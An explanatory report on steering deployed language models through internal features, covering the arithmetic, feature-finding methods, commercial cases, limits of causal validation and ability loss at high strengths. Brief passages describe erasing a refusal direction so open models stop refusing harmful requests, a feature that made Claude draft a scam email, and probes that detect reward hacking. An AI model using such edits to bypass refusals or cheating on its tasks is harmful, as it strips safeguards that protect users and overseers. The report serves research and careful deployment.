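# Risks of Steering a Deployed Language Model Through Its Internal Features

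## Steering a language model through its internal features while it serves users

Steering means changing a language model's internal activity while it generates text, in order to change how it behaves. It doesn't alter the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Researchers steer models to find out what particular internal patterns do. A company can also steer a model it runs for customers, for example to shorten its answers or stop a recurring mistake, but any side effects then reach the customers too.

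### How a model writes, and where the change goes in

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes this loop as repeating many times a second. Live inference means running a model this way to answer real users rather than to test it.

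The residual stream is the set of vectors passed between a language model's layers, one for each token. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, each vector holds 5,376 numbers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector.

This additive design makes steering easy. A program can add its own vector between two layers, and all the later layers will process it as part of the total. The effect also spreads to later text, because the vectors for later tokens depend on those for earlier ones, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next.

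### Features and how researchers find them

The residual stream is a list of numbers that is opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the internal activity that they can link to a concept or a behaviour. The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a specific combination of neurons in that model activates when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or shows a picture of it. A feature direction is the vector that someone adds or subtracts to turn such a feature up or down.

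One way to find feature directions is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Mark Bissell of the interpretability company Goodfire described the usual procedure in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from February 2026. The team runs a large amount of text through the model, trains the SAE on the recorded activations, and labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. In Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, feature 43205 was associated with Gen Z slang. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) published ready-made features for the Gemma 3 models and illustrated them with a "pirate" set that makes the model answer in pirate talk.

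An SAE learns its features from data, so it may not find the one an operator wants. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that "hallucination" would probably be split across twenty features. Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that simple classifiers trained on raw activations had in many cases detected unwanted behaviour better than classifiers built on SAE features.

The simpler method is to collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, average the model's activations over each group, and use the difference between the averages as the direction. The finance company Ramp, which built a public steering tool, used about 70 pairs of sentences per concept. One pair matches "I track every receipt and categorize all my expenses" with the same sentence about workouts and exercises, so the two differ mainly in topic. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Means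 LLM Steering Is Interesting Again* (2026), gives an even simpler recipe: run a hundred prompts, run them again with "respond tersely" appended, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The weak point is the choice of examples, because if the two groups also differ in length or tone, the direction will include some of that difference.

A third source is the model's own neurons, which need no further training or labelled data. When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the strength of the activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors as feature directions in open models and found that they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Researchers had long thought that single neurons mixed too many functions to be used this way. In an October 2026 essay, quoted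 at length in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it.

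The same caution applies to every method, since the label on a feature is a researcher's hypothesis about it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Applying a direction more strongly can therefore produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one. Hewitt built the vector to do this, so the experiment does not show that directions found in the ordinary way behave like this.

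### Adding, clamping and removing

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream vector at some layer and token, v is the feature direction, a is the steering strength, and h' is the vector that the next layer receives. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (1, 2, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a = 4, the program adds 4v = (2.4, 3.2, 0) to h, and the next layer receives h' = (3.4, 5.2, 5).

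When v has length one, as it does here, h·v is a simple measure of how active the feature is. Multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and summing the products gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 before steering and 6.2 after it. Adding a direction raises this measure by the same amount at every token, whether the feature was inactive or already strong.

Clamping sets the reading to a chosen value instead, so the program has to calculate the push separately for each token. Removing a direction subtracts all of it that is present, which leaves a reading of zero. The table shows the three operations applied to the token above and to a second token, h = (5, 5, 1), where the feature's reading starts at 7.

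| Operation | New vector | Reading of 2.2 becomes | Reading of 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add with strength 4 | h + 4v | 6.2 | 11 |
| Clamp to 6 | h + (6 − h·v)v | 6 | 6 |
| Remove | h − (h·v)v | 0 | 0 |

At the second token, clamping to 6 lowers the feature's activity, although the operator presumably meant to raise it. With an SAE, the reading is the SAE's estimate of the feature's activity, but the same reasoning applies.

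People often confuse removing a feature with adding a negative amount of it. For example, *Steering*, a guide from the public feature library Neuronpedia, says that a negative strength "removes" a feature. In the arithmetic above, a strength of −4 takes the first token past zero, from 2.2 to −1.8, and leaves the second at 3. True removal has no strength setting. Its best-known use concerns refusal. The software company Ultralytics summarises, in its glossary, experiments on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in which erasing one direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

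Strengths from different projects are not comparable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a laboratory study, scaled its direction to length one, so the strength alone sets the size of the push. Ramp found that its concept vectors had different lengths, shorter for "absurdism" than for "marine biology", so the same setting pushed the model by different amounts. A strength such as 0.75 means little unless the vector, the layer and the model are also known.

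### Live service, laboratory tests, training and monitoring

Steering uses the same arithmetic in a laboratory and in a live service, but the person applying it controls less in a live service. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used 100 items, half to compute the steering direction and half to test it. The researchers added the direction at layer 40, at every token, and made the model always choose its highest-scoring next token, so that only the steering strength could cause differences between the outputs. A run at strength zero served as the control. A test like this can establish that the direction changes the behaviour on those prompts. An operator of a live service has no fixed list of prompts, and each user normally sees only the steered answer, without an unsteered one for comparison.

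Serving software also complicates steering. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running models, stores the residual stream in two pieces. *VERS* (2026) steered the small open model Qwen3-1.7B inside vLLM and had to edit the sum of the two pieces. It also audited the runs to confirm that the changes were applied to the intended tokens.

Training changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again or restores an old copy. Bissell compares training to modifying pipes and steering to modifying the water flowing through them. Some training methods use features and so resemble steering. Harry Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reported in November 2026 on a Goodfire technique that reads signals inside a model and uses them to decide which answers training should reward. The technique changes the weights, so nobody needs to modify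 the activations while the model serves users.

Monitoring is even easier to mistake for steering, because it uses the same features and often the same software. A monitor reads the model's activations and flags problems without changing the computation. Booth reports that Anthropic already runs small classifiers called probes on its models' activations to catch trouble before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task. If such a probe is wrong, it misses a problem or raises a false alarm, whereas a badly chosen steering direction changes the answer itself.

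### Why operators want it

Steering is attractive mainly because it is fast. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) start with a provider that discovers a fault in a model other products already depend on. Taking the model down to retrain and redeploy it would disrupt everyone using those products, so the provider wants a patch it can apply while the service runs. Steering suits this because the patch is one vector and a few settings.

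Steering is also easy to undo, because setting its strength to zero restores the original model. Ramp calls the method lightweight and reversible for this reason. However, text that the model wrote under steering stays in the chat and continues to influence later answers.

Goodfire made the commercial case for steering in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024. The company argued that an instruction to be concise is more or less on or off, while a feature for conciseness can be adjusted by degrees. A business with ten kinds of customer could keep one prompt and adjust the features for each. Goodfire called this "zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but noted that steering cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. Goodfire's staff later gave a less favorable assessment of whether steering beats a good prompt or fine-tuning.

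### Who has steered models in live use

Golden Gate Claude, released in May 2024, remains the clearest case of a large company steering a model in front of the public. Anthropic turned up Claude 3 Sonnet's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let anyone talk to the result on its ordinary website for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels and got instructions to pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and keep the bridge open to pedestrians. Anthropic described the demonstration as precise and surgical, but also warned that the model might behave in unexpected, even jarring, ways. Both descriptions were accurate, since the company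 changed exactly the feature it meant to change and this still ruined the pretzel recipe.

Goodfire tried to sell steering as a product. Its service Ember let developers adjust SAE features in open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. At the launch, Goodfire named the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten among the organisations already using it. Ember is no longer offered, and Goodfire announced in a February 2026 notice on its 2024 article that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration and API. Deng, in the podcast that month, said that steering with the first API "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". She described Rakuten's production system as scanning user queries for personal information so that private data does not go to outside providers, which is monitoring rather than steering. Goodfire's current product is Silico. *Build AI models the way you write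 software*, published by Goodfire, presents it as a platform for understanding, debugging and training models and does not list a live steering service.

Goodfire still uses steering, and it supplies some of the little evidence from very large models. In the podcast, Bissell switched on the slang feature while Kimi K2 was looking for a bug in a large body of code. The model's reasoning and answers both shifted into slang, and it could still call its software tools. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes the engineering behind such work on the related Kimi K2 Thinking, including recording 3 billion activations in one overnight run. Steering a trillion-parameter model in real time is therefore feasible. But Bissell called the demonstration hacky and fragile, and it changed the model's style without any measurement of what else changed.

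IBM's vLLM-Hook, a plug-in described by Ko and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to make steering part of ordinary serving. The operator writes a configuration file naming the layers, the vector, the strength and the method, and can override these settings for a single request. Steering then runs inside vLLM and slows serving only slightly. The project does not cover finding the right vector, which happens before the plug-in is used, or, by extension, showing that the vector is right. Of the eight uses that Ko and colleagues list, one is steering and the other seven only read the model's internal states.

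Operators can steer a model this way only if they have access to its weights. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives the example of an imaginary bank whose customised model recommends a rival's product 1% of the time, until the tool finds and corrects the connections at fault. The article also reports that several businesses use the plug-in and names one, the start-up KRNEL, but does not specify whether any of them steer their models or only monitor them.

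*How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes Ramp's public tool for chatting with a steered Gemma 3 27B. A user picks any concept, and the system computes a direction for it and steers the model along that direction. When steered towards expense management, the model wrote that fluctuating temperatures are a lot like fluctuating reimbursement cycles. Ramp first used the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B but dropped it, partly because strong steering made it switch to Mandarin mid-answer.

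For Gemma, the team generated 1,280 answers and had another language model grade them. The answers covered eight choices of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. Adding the direction at five spread-out layers produced no unusable answers, even at 0.75, the highest strength in the sweep. Adding it at a block of twelve late layers made 83% of answers unusable at 0.55. Ramp chose the five layers and offers presets at 0.55, 0.75 and 1. The strongest preset is above the range of the published sweep, although Ramp says it calibrated the presets through testing across a range of concepts. The company calls Steer an experimental project and warns against treating the results as general properties of either model.

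Hobbyists also have steering tools. Neuronpedia offers sliders for the features in its library, and DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash locally, included steering from early on. When Goedecke looked at DwarfStar 4 in May 2026, its steering did little more than adjust how verbose the answers were.

No public document shows a large commercial assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini using feature steering as a regular part of its service. Goedecke argues that the companies able to steer don't need to, because they can train the behaviour they want into the model, while most of their customers can't steer because they have no access to the activations. Deng of Goodfire conceded in February 2026 that it was "not clear what the product is". A company could be steering without saying so, since nothing obliges it to disclose this. Without published service records,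 what is known about the risks comes almost entirely from laboratory experiments and public demonstrations.

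## What it means for a feature intervention to be validated

An intervention is validated when an experiment has shown that it changes its target behaviour on a stated set of prompts. Researchers turn a feature up or down, run the model on the prompts, and compare its answers with those it gives without steering. In 2024, Anthropic ran such experiments on features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model normally refused to write a scam email, but it drafted one when the researchers turned up a feature strongly enough. Because changing the features changed the behaviour, the company concluded that they "causally shape the model's behavior" and do more than accompany certain words in the input.

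The experiment supports that conclusion. But an operator who plans to steer a live service needs to know several other things, and could easily assume, mistakenly, that "validated" covers them.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (February 2026) that interpretability researchers often word their claims more strongly than their experiments allow. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claims. A claim of association is that two things occur together. A claim of intervention is that changing one of them changes the other. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a single case if something had been different. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one below it, so evidence of association cannot establish a claim of intervention.

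Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A jailbreak, in the table, is a prompt written to get round that refusal.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur when the model refuses? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses this layer to refuse |
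| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | A jailbreak succeeded. What change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in that one run | Whether it would do so for other prompts |

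A classifier might predict refusal almost perfectly from one layer's activations, yet changing those activations might not affect whether the model refuses. Something earlier in the model could be causing both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues would say that the effect of changing the layer is not identifiable from the classifier's accuracy, meaning that the same accuracy is consistent with several possible effects.

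A steering test is evidence about intervention. The researchers set the activations themselves, leave the rest of the computation alone and measure a difference between two averages:

effect = average of m with steering − average of m without steering

Here m is whatever the researchers chose to measure, and both averages are taken over the test prompts. Suppose m is 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies, and the test has 100 harmful prompts. The model refuses 60 of them without steering and 85 with steering, so the effect is 0.25. Steering may have turned 25 compliant answers into refusals, but the effect would be the same if it had turned 30 compliant answers into refusals and 5 refusals into compliant answers. We therefore can't infer from the average how steering affects any particular prompt.

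After a harmful answer, an operator will want to know whether steering would have prevented it, which is a counterfactual question. Such questions are easier to answer for language models than in medicine, because a developer can run the same prompt with and without steering while keeping the randomness in token sampling fixed. Joshi and colleagues still regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable in practice, since one first has to specify everything that stays fixed. This is hard in conversations because, if steering had changed the model's first answer, the user might well have written a different second message, which a rerun cannot supply.

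A steering test also cannot show that a feature is the only cause of a behaviour. If turning a feature up produces refusals, the feature is sufficient for refusal on those prompts, but the model may have other routes to the same result. This matters most to an operator who turns a feature down and hopes that a behaviour has gone for good. A similar problem arises in "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained in this way to lower their scores on a test of cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning changes the weights, so this is not a result about steering, but in both cases a lower test score is weaker evidence than it looks that the ability is gone.

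Joshi and colleagues call a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal or politeness a "control handle". Calling it the model's refusal variable makes a stronger claim, that the model itself uses this direction to determine whether to refuse. The vector might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or act by putting the model into internal states that it never reaches without steering. Evidence for the stronger claim would include the vector working on new kinds of prompts and affecting only the concept in question.

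They rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how common such overstatement is. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method had established. The count depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it is a better measure of how easily readers could be misled than of how many findings are wrong.

### From "validated" to "safe to deploy"

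An operator who moves from a successful steering test to a live service is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Steering changed the target behaviour in the tests.
2. The tests resemble the use.
3. Nothing else that matters changed.
4. The live system is the same as the one in the tests.

Therefore, steering is safe to deploy.

"Safe" here means that the steered service does what the operator wanted and is otherwise no worse than the unsteered one. Under this definition, the conclusion follows if all four premises are true. A causal test provides evidence for the first premise.

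Suppose a company amplifies a conciseness feature in its customer service model, and the average answer to 100 test questions falls from 300 words to 180. If the company also tried a random vector of the same magnitude and found that it did not shorten the answers, the first premise is well supported. The chosen direction shortens answers to those questions, and not every vector of that size would do the same.

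The second premise concerns prompts that are not in the calculation. The two averages cover only the test questions, but customers will send their own, perhaps in other languages or with a long complaint attached. In causal inference, this problem is called transportability, which means the conditions under which an effect measured in one population carries over to another. Joshi and colleagues list cases where effects in language models did not carry over. Some edits to a model's knowledge vanished when someone rephrased the question, and some steering vectors became badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. The company can support the premise by drawing the test questions at random from its own logs. That support would come from the sampling rather than the causal test, which would look just as convincing on poorly chosen questions.

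The third premise is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out an open-ended list of faults. The company measured only length, so it would count a shorter answer as a success even if the answer left out the warning that two medicines should not be taken together. Even a company that checks for missing warnings may check too few answers. If steering causes a serious omission in one answer in a thousand, a test of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 answers, and somebody has to read them looking for the right fault.

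Fourth, a steering test assumes that everything except the steered activations stays the same. A live service may sample tokens at random, while the test always took the highest-scoring one, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did. The serving software may apply the vector in a slightly different place, a customer may add instructions, and the company may later replace the model with a newer one. Engineers can check for these differences, as *VERS* did by auditing which tokens received the change, but these checks are separate from the causal test.

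Operators can accept weaker evidence for the four premises when a failure would do little harm. For example, an intervention that might make a joke less funny needs less evidence than one that might remove a medical warning.

Some researchers think much of this worry about causes is unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues (2025), who argue for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose test tasks that stand in well for the real goal and judge a method by how the model behaves on them. An operator who takes this view does not need to know what a steering vector represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would pass the task but fail at the real goal.

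For deployment, the pragmatists seem at least half right. A large test on real traffic, with many measurements, would directly support the second and third premises, whatever the vector represents. But it would cover only the traffic seen so far and the faults that somebody thought to measure. Beyond that, the operator has to predict the feature's effects from some idea of what the feature is, and usually the only idea available is its label.

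### A feature's label and its effect

Most SAE labels come from the passages that activate the feature. A language model usually writes the label, and a program scores it by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Neither step requires changing the feature, so a high score doesn't show that changing a feature labelled "coffee" will affect talk of coffee and leave everything else alone.

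Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared labels with effects in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used ready-made SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features in each, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They describe their method as clamping, but it multiplies a feature's current activity where ordinary clamping would set a fixed value:

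new activity = (1 + c) × old activity

With c = 2 the activity triples, with c = −1 it disappears, and with c = −2 it changes sign.

A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved much as hoped. It activated on "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on coffee terms in German and Japanese, though it missed words such as "portafilter". Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but with c = 2 it wrote about coffee. In a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product from Brazil, steering with c = −2 changed the continuation from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

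Another feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it activates on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed it (c = −20) and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used the word "casket" instead. An operator who chose this feature by its label and tested it on questions about drinks would have had no reason to test it on prompts about funerals.

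Strictly, this is a case of a wrong label. What activates the feature agrees with what it suppresses, but the description doesn't match. A feature labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" raises a different difficulty. It also activates on exposure in photography, which the label doesn't suggest, and turning it down suppressed the word there. Turning it down also changed how the model continued "When doing chemical experiments". Without steering, the model recommended protective glasses, but with c = −10 it wrote about pouring out chemicals and mixing acids and bases. This second effect fits the label quite well, but someone who turned the feature down to make a model sound less alarming might not have expected to lose safety advice.

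Ronge and colleagues picked these examples, so they do not show how often labels mislead. The researchers also describe features for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" whose labels, activity and effects all matched. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical work should not fail in ways this easy to find. That is fair, but an operator choosing one feature for one purpose would also want to know how often such failures occur.

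A neuron in the slightly different Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows more clearly that what activates a neuron can differ from what it makes the model output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neuron 2760 of layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so anyone searching the descriptions for a "John" neuron would miss it.

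*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arad and colleagues (2025) divided SAE features into two types. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, while output features have an effect on its writing that people can understand. How well a feature steers depends on its type. An operator should therefore pick features by changing them and looking at the output, rather than assume that the feature most active on relevant text will steer best.

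Selecting features by their activity is still common, partly because it takes little compute. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses two such methods as baselines. One computes the difference between the averages of two sets of text, using SAE features instead of raw activations. It then builds a steering vector from the features with the most positive and most negative differences. This finds features that distinguish the two sets, but their effect on the output has to be tested separately.

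Picking features by their effect assumes that the effect is stable enough to find. Hoang and colleagues tested this with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active and ran the model twice on each prompt from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, once with the feature and once with it removed. They measured the feature's effect on each prompt as the difference between the two sets of next-token scores, then checked whether these effects pointed in the same direction.

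Their main measure of agreement is an average. Scale each effect to length one, call the result for prompt i vᵢ, and then:

C = average of vᵢ·vₖ over all pairs of different prompts i and k

If removing the feature changes the scores in the same direction on every prompt, C is 1. If the changes are unrelated, C is near 0. If two of three prompts change in exactly the same direction and the third changes in the opposite direction, the pairwise products are 1, −1 and −1, and their average, C, is −0.33. A feature with a high C behaves as a user would expect from a steering slider, because the same setting has a consistent effect across prompts.

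Features with a single consistent direction were rare. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 features that help the model recall which country a city is in had enough data to analyse, and 25 of them had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had a more complicated structure, usually spread over several directions. The team also tested 239 features for operations on the prompt itself, such as copying a word from earlier in the text or applying a made-up rule, and three had a single direction. A copying feature would not be expected to have one, since it has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

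The model still depends heavily on the features for operations. In a task that required matching words to labels given in the prompt, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were about equally active left accuracy at an average of 93.6% over 20 repetitions. Evidently, a set of features can pass a well-controlled causal test even if none of them offers a stable direction for steering.

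More than 25 features in ten thousand may be able to steer a model, because behaviour can be consistent when token scores are not. An effective intervention towards coffee, for example, should raise the score of "espresso" in one sentence and "cup" in another. Hoang and colleagues also removed features instead of adding them, studied only one-token answers, and left open whether larger models behave the same way. Their results still undermine the assumption that a change seen on a few prompts will appear on the rest.

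### Whether a clean unit has a contained effect

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that language models are easier to interpret than people in the field had thought. If so, an operator could find a neuron with one known function and steer with that instead of using an SAE. This might remove part of the worry about the third premise.

Cammarata makes the boldest version of this claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that neurons seem to have unrelated meanings because they grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", went on to "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which contains neither. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of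 parameters, including Kimi K3, so this is one of the few findings here that covers models near the frontier. However, it concerns how readable the neurons are, not what happens when someone steers with them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, so researchers can trace a model's computation without training a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated a neuron or was random text. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

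How much has changed is in dispute. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the early model GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons randomly sampled from the same model. Zvi cautions that the figures in the more dramatic comparison, 1.7% and 90%, are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata agrees that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen and calls the audit preliminary.

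Even if the optimists are right about nearly every neuron, that would not guarantee that steering with a clean neuron has a contained effect, because a neuron is normally active only some of the time. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", since it adds little of its vector unless the context activates it. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run of the same model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The researchers who found neurons to be clean studied them with this gating in place, but an operator who adds a neuron's vector at every token removes it. A neuron that promotes "John" where that name is expected will then also promote it in the middle of a recipe.

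An intervention's effects can also spread through a feature's offshoots, the related subjects that activate it more weakly. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Switching it off to stop a model from mentioning the Titanic would also remove whatever it contributes to those subjects. The loss may be small, because weak activity seemed to matter little in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, but nobody should assume it is zero. Their work also includes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a short test could easily miss.

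A neuron's effect also depends on what later layers do with its output. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A full account of each neuron alone would not reveal this. This matters in practice because changing a single neuron often has little effect. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. An operator who needs a strong effect will therefore often have to change a group of neurons or push one very hard, and the tests that found no problems with each neuron covered neither situation.

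*Neuron Persona Library* tested how far the effect of one neuron can reach in a language model with 442,368 neurons. It pushed each neuron up and then down on its own, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. It seems unlikely that so many neurons mainly control the model's identity, so for many of them the change was probably a side effect. More than nine in ten replies fell into neither group, which suggests that a single push often doesn't disrupt the model's answer to this question. A harder push might give a different count, and the experiment tested only one question.

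Clean neurons would still be useful to an operator. Shone and Dunlap chose theirs by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output, which avoids much of the problem with labels. They found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods, but that finding covers only how well each changes behaviour, and the trained methods also have side effects. A readable neuron mainly helps an operator guess where side effects will appear and test there first. For the Titanic neuron, those tests would begin with questions about other ships.

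## Steering strength and the loss of general ability

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the target behaviour, and how much worse depends largely on the steering strength. At low strengths the answers barely change, and at high strengths the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. The usable range lies in between and can vary by feature, layer or prompt.

### Finding a usable strength

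An attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude in an open model shows how narrow the range can be. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, using one SAE feature in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers. The feature direction had length one, so to judge whether the strength a was large, they compared it with the usual length of the residual stream vector at that layer:

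relative strength = a / typical length of h

In this model, the typical activation length at a layer is roughly the layer's number, so a strength of 8 is a little over half the typical length at layer 15. The same strength would be about 0.7 of the typical length at layer 11 and 0.3 at layer 27, so an operator who moves a direction to another layer has to search for a suitable strength again.

Adding a vector of half the typical length changes the direction of h considerably. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If v is perpendicular to h and half as long, adding it to h makes the vector 12% longer and turns it by 27 degrees. If v is as long as h, the turn is 45 degrees. The turn matters more than the extra length, because each later layer rescales the vector to a standard size before using it.

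Below about half the typical activation, steering had little visible effect. Around that point the answers began to mention the tower, and their fluency dropped abruptly. At higher strengths the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The right strength also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its business ideas contained no clear reference to the tower. It worked the tower into the business ideas at 11, but then answered "Who are you?" with gibberish.

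The researchers then tested the best steering strength on 400 prompts and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 2. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model told to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency. Clamping the feature instead of adding to it produced more mentions of the tower without further damage, and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent. Some of the damage therefore came from settings an operator can change.

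The strength needed for steering varies, so half the typical activation is not a general rule. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that the added vector often had to be at least as long as the activation, including in experiments that covered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing a direction in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the strength needed depended on the method. SAE features needed larger changes than directions derived from the model's output vocabulary.

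Bhalla and colleagues steered models towards ten simple topics, such as chess and snow, on 210 prompts. As they steered more strongly, more answers mentioned the topic until the rate levelled off, but the answers became less coherent. They call this the coherence-intervention trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with an SAE feature for yoga at a relative strength of 0.9 made the model describe a yoga class in a tree as the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted. At 1.2, the model got stuck repeating "a sequence that is". With most methods, the words repeated at excessive strength had nothing to do with yoga, so the stronger steering no longer even produced the intended topic. The researchers chose open-ended prompts that could fit almost any topic, so these results are closer to a best case than to ordinary use.

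### What extra strength does to the next token

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what should happen as strength increases. They studied a simplified language model and a steering vector made from the difference between two averages. Their measure of general ability was cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. For small strengths, they proved that

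increase in loss ≈ ½ · V · a²

V measures how unevenly the steering vector affects the possible next tokens. Each token's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is after text about the target concept than after other text. V is the variance of this score over the tokens the model might write next, averaged over contexts.

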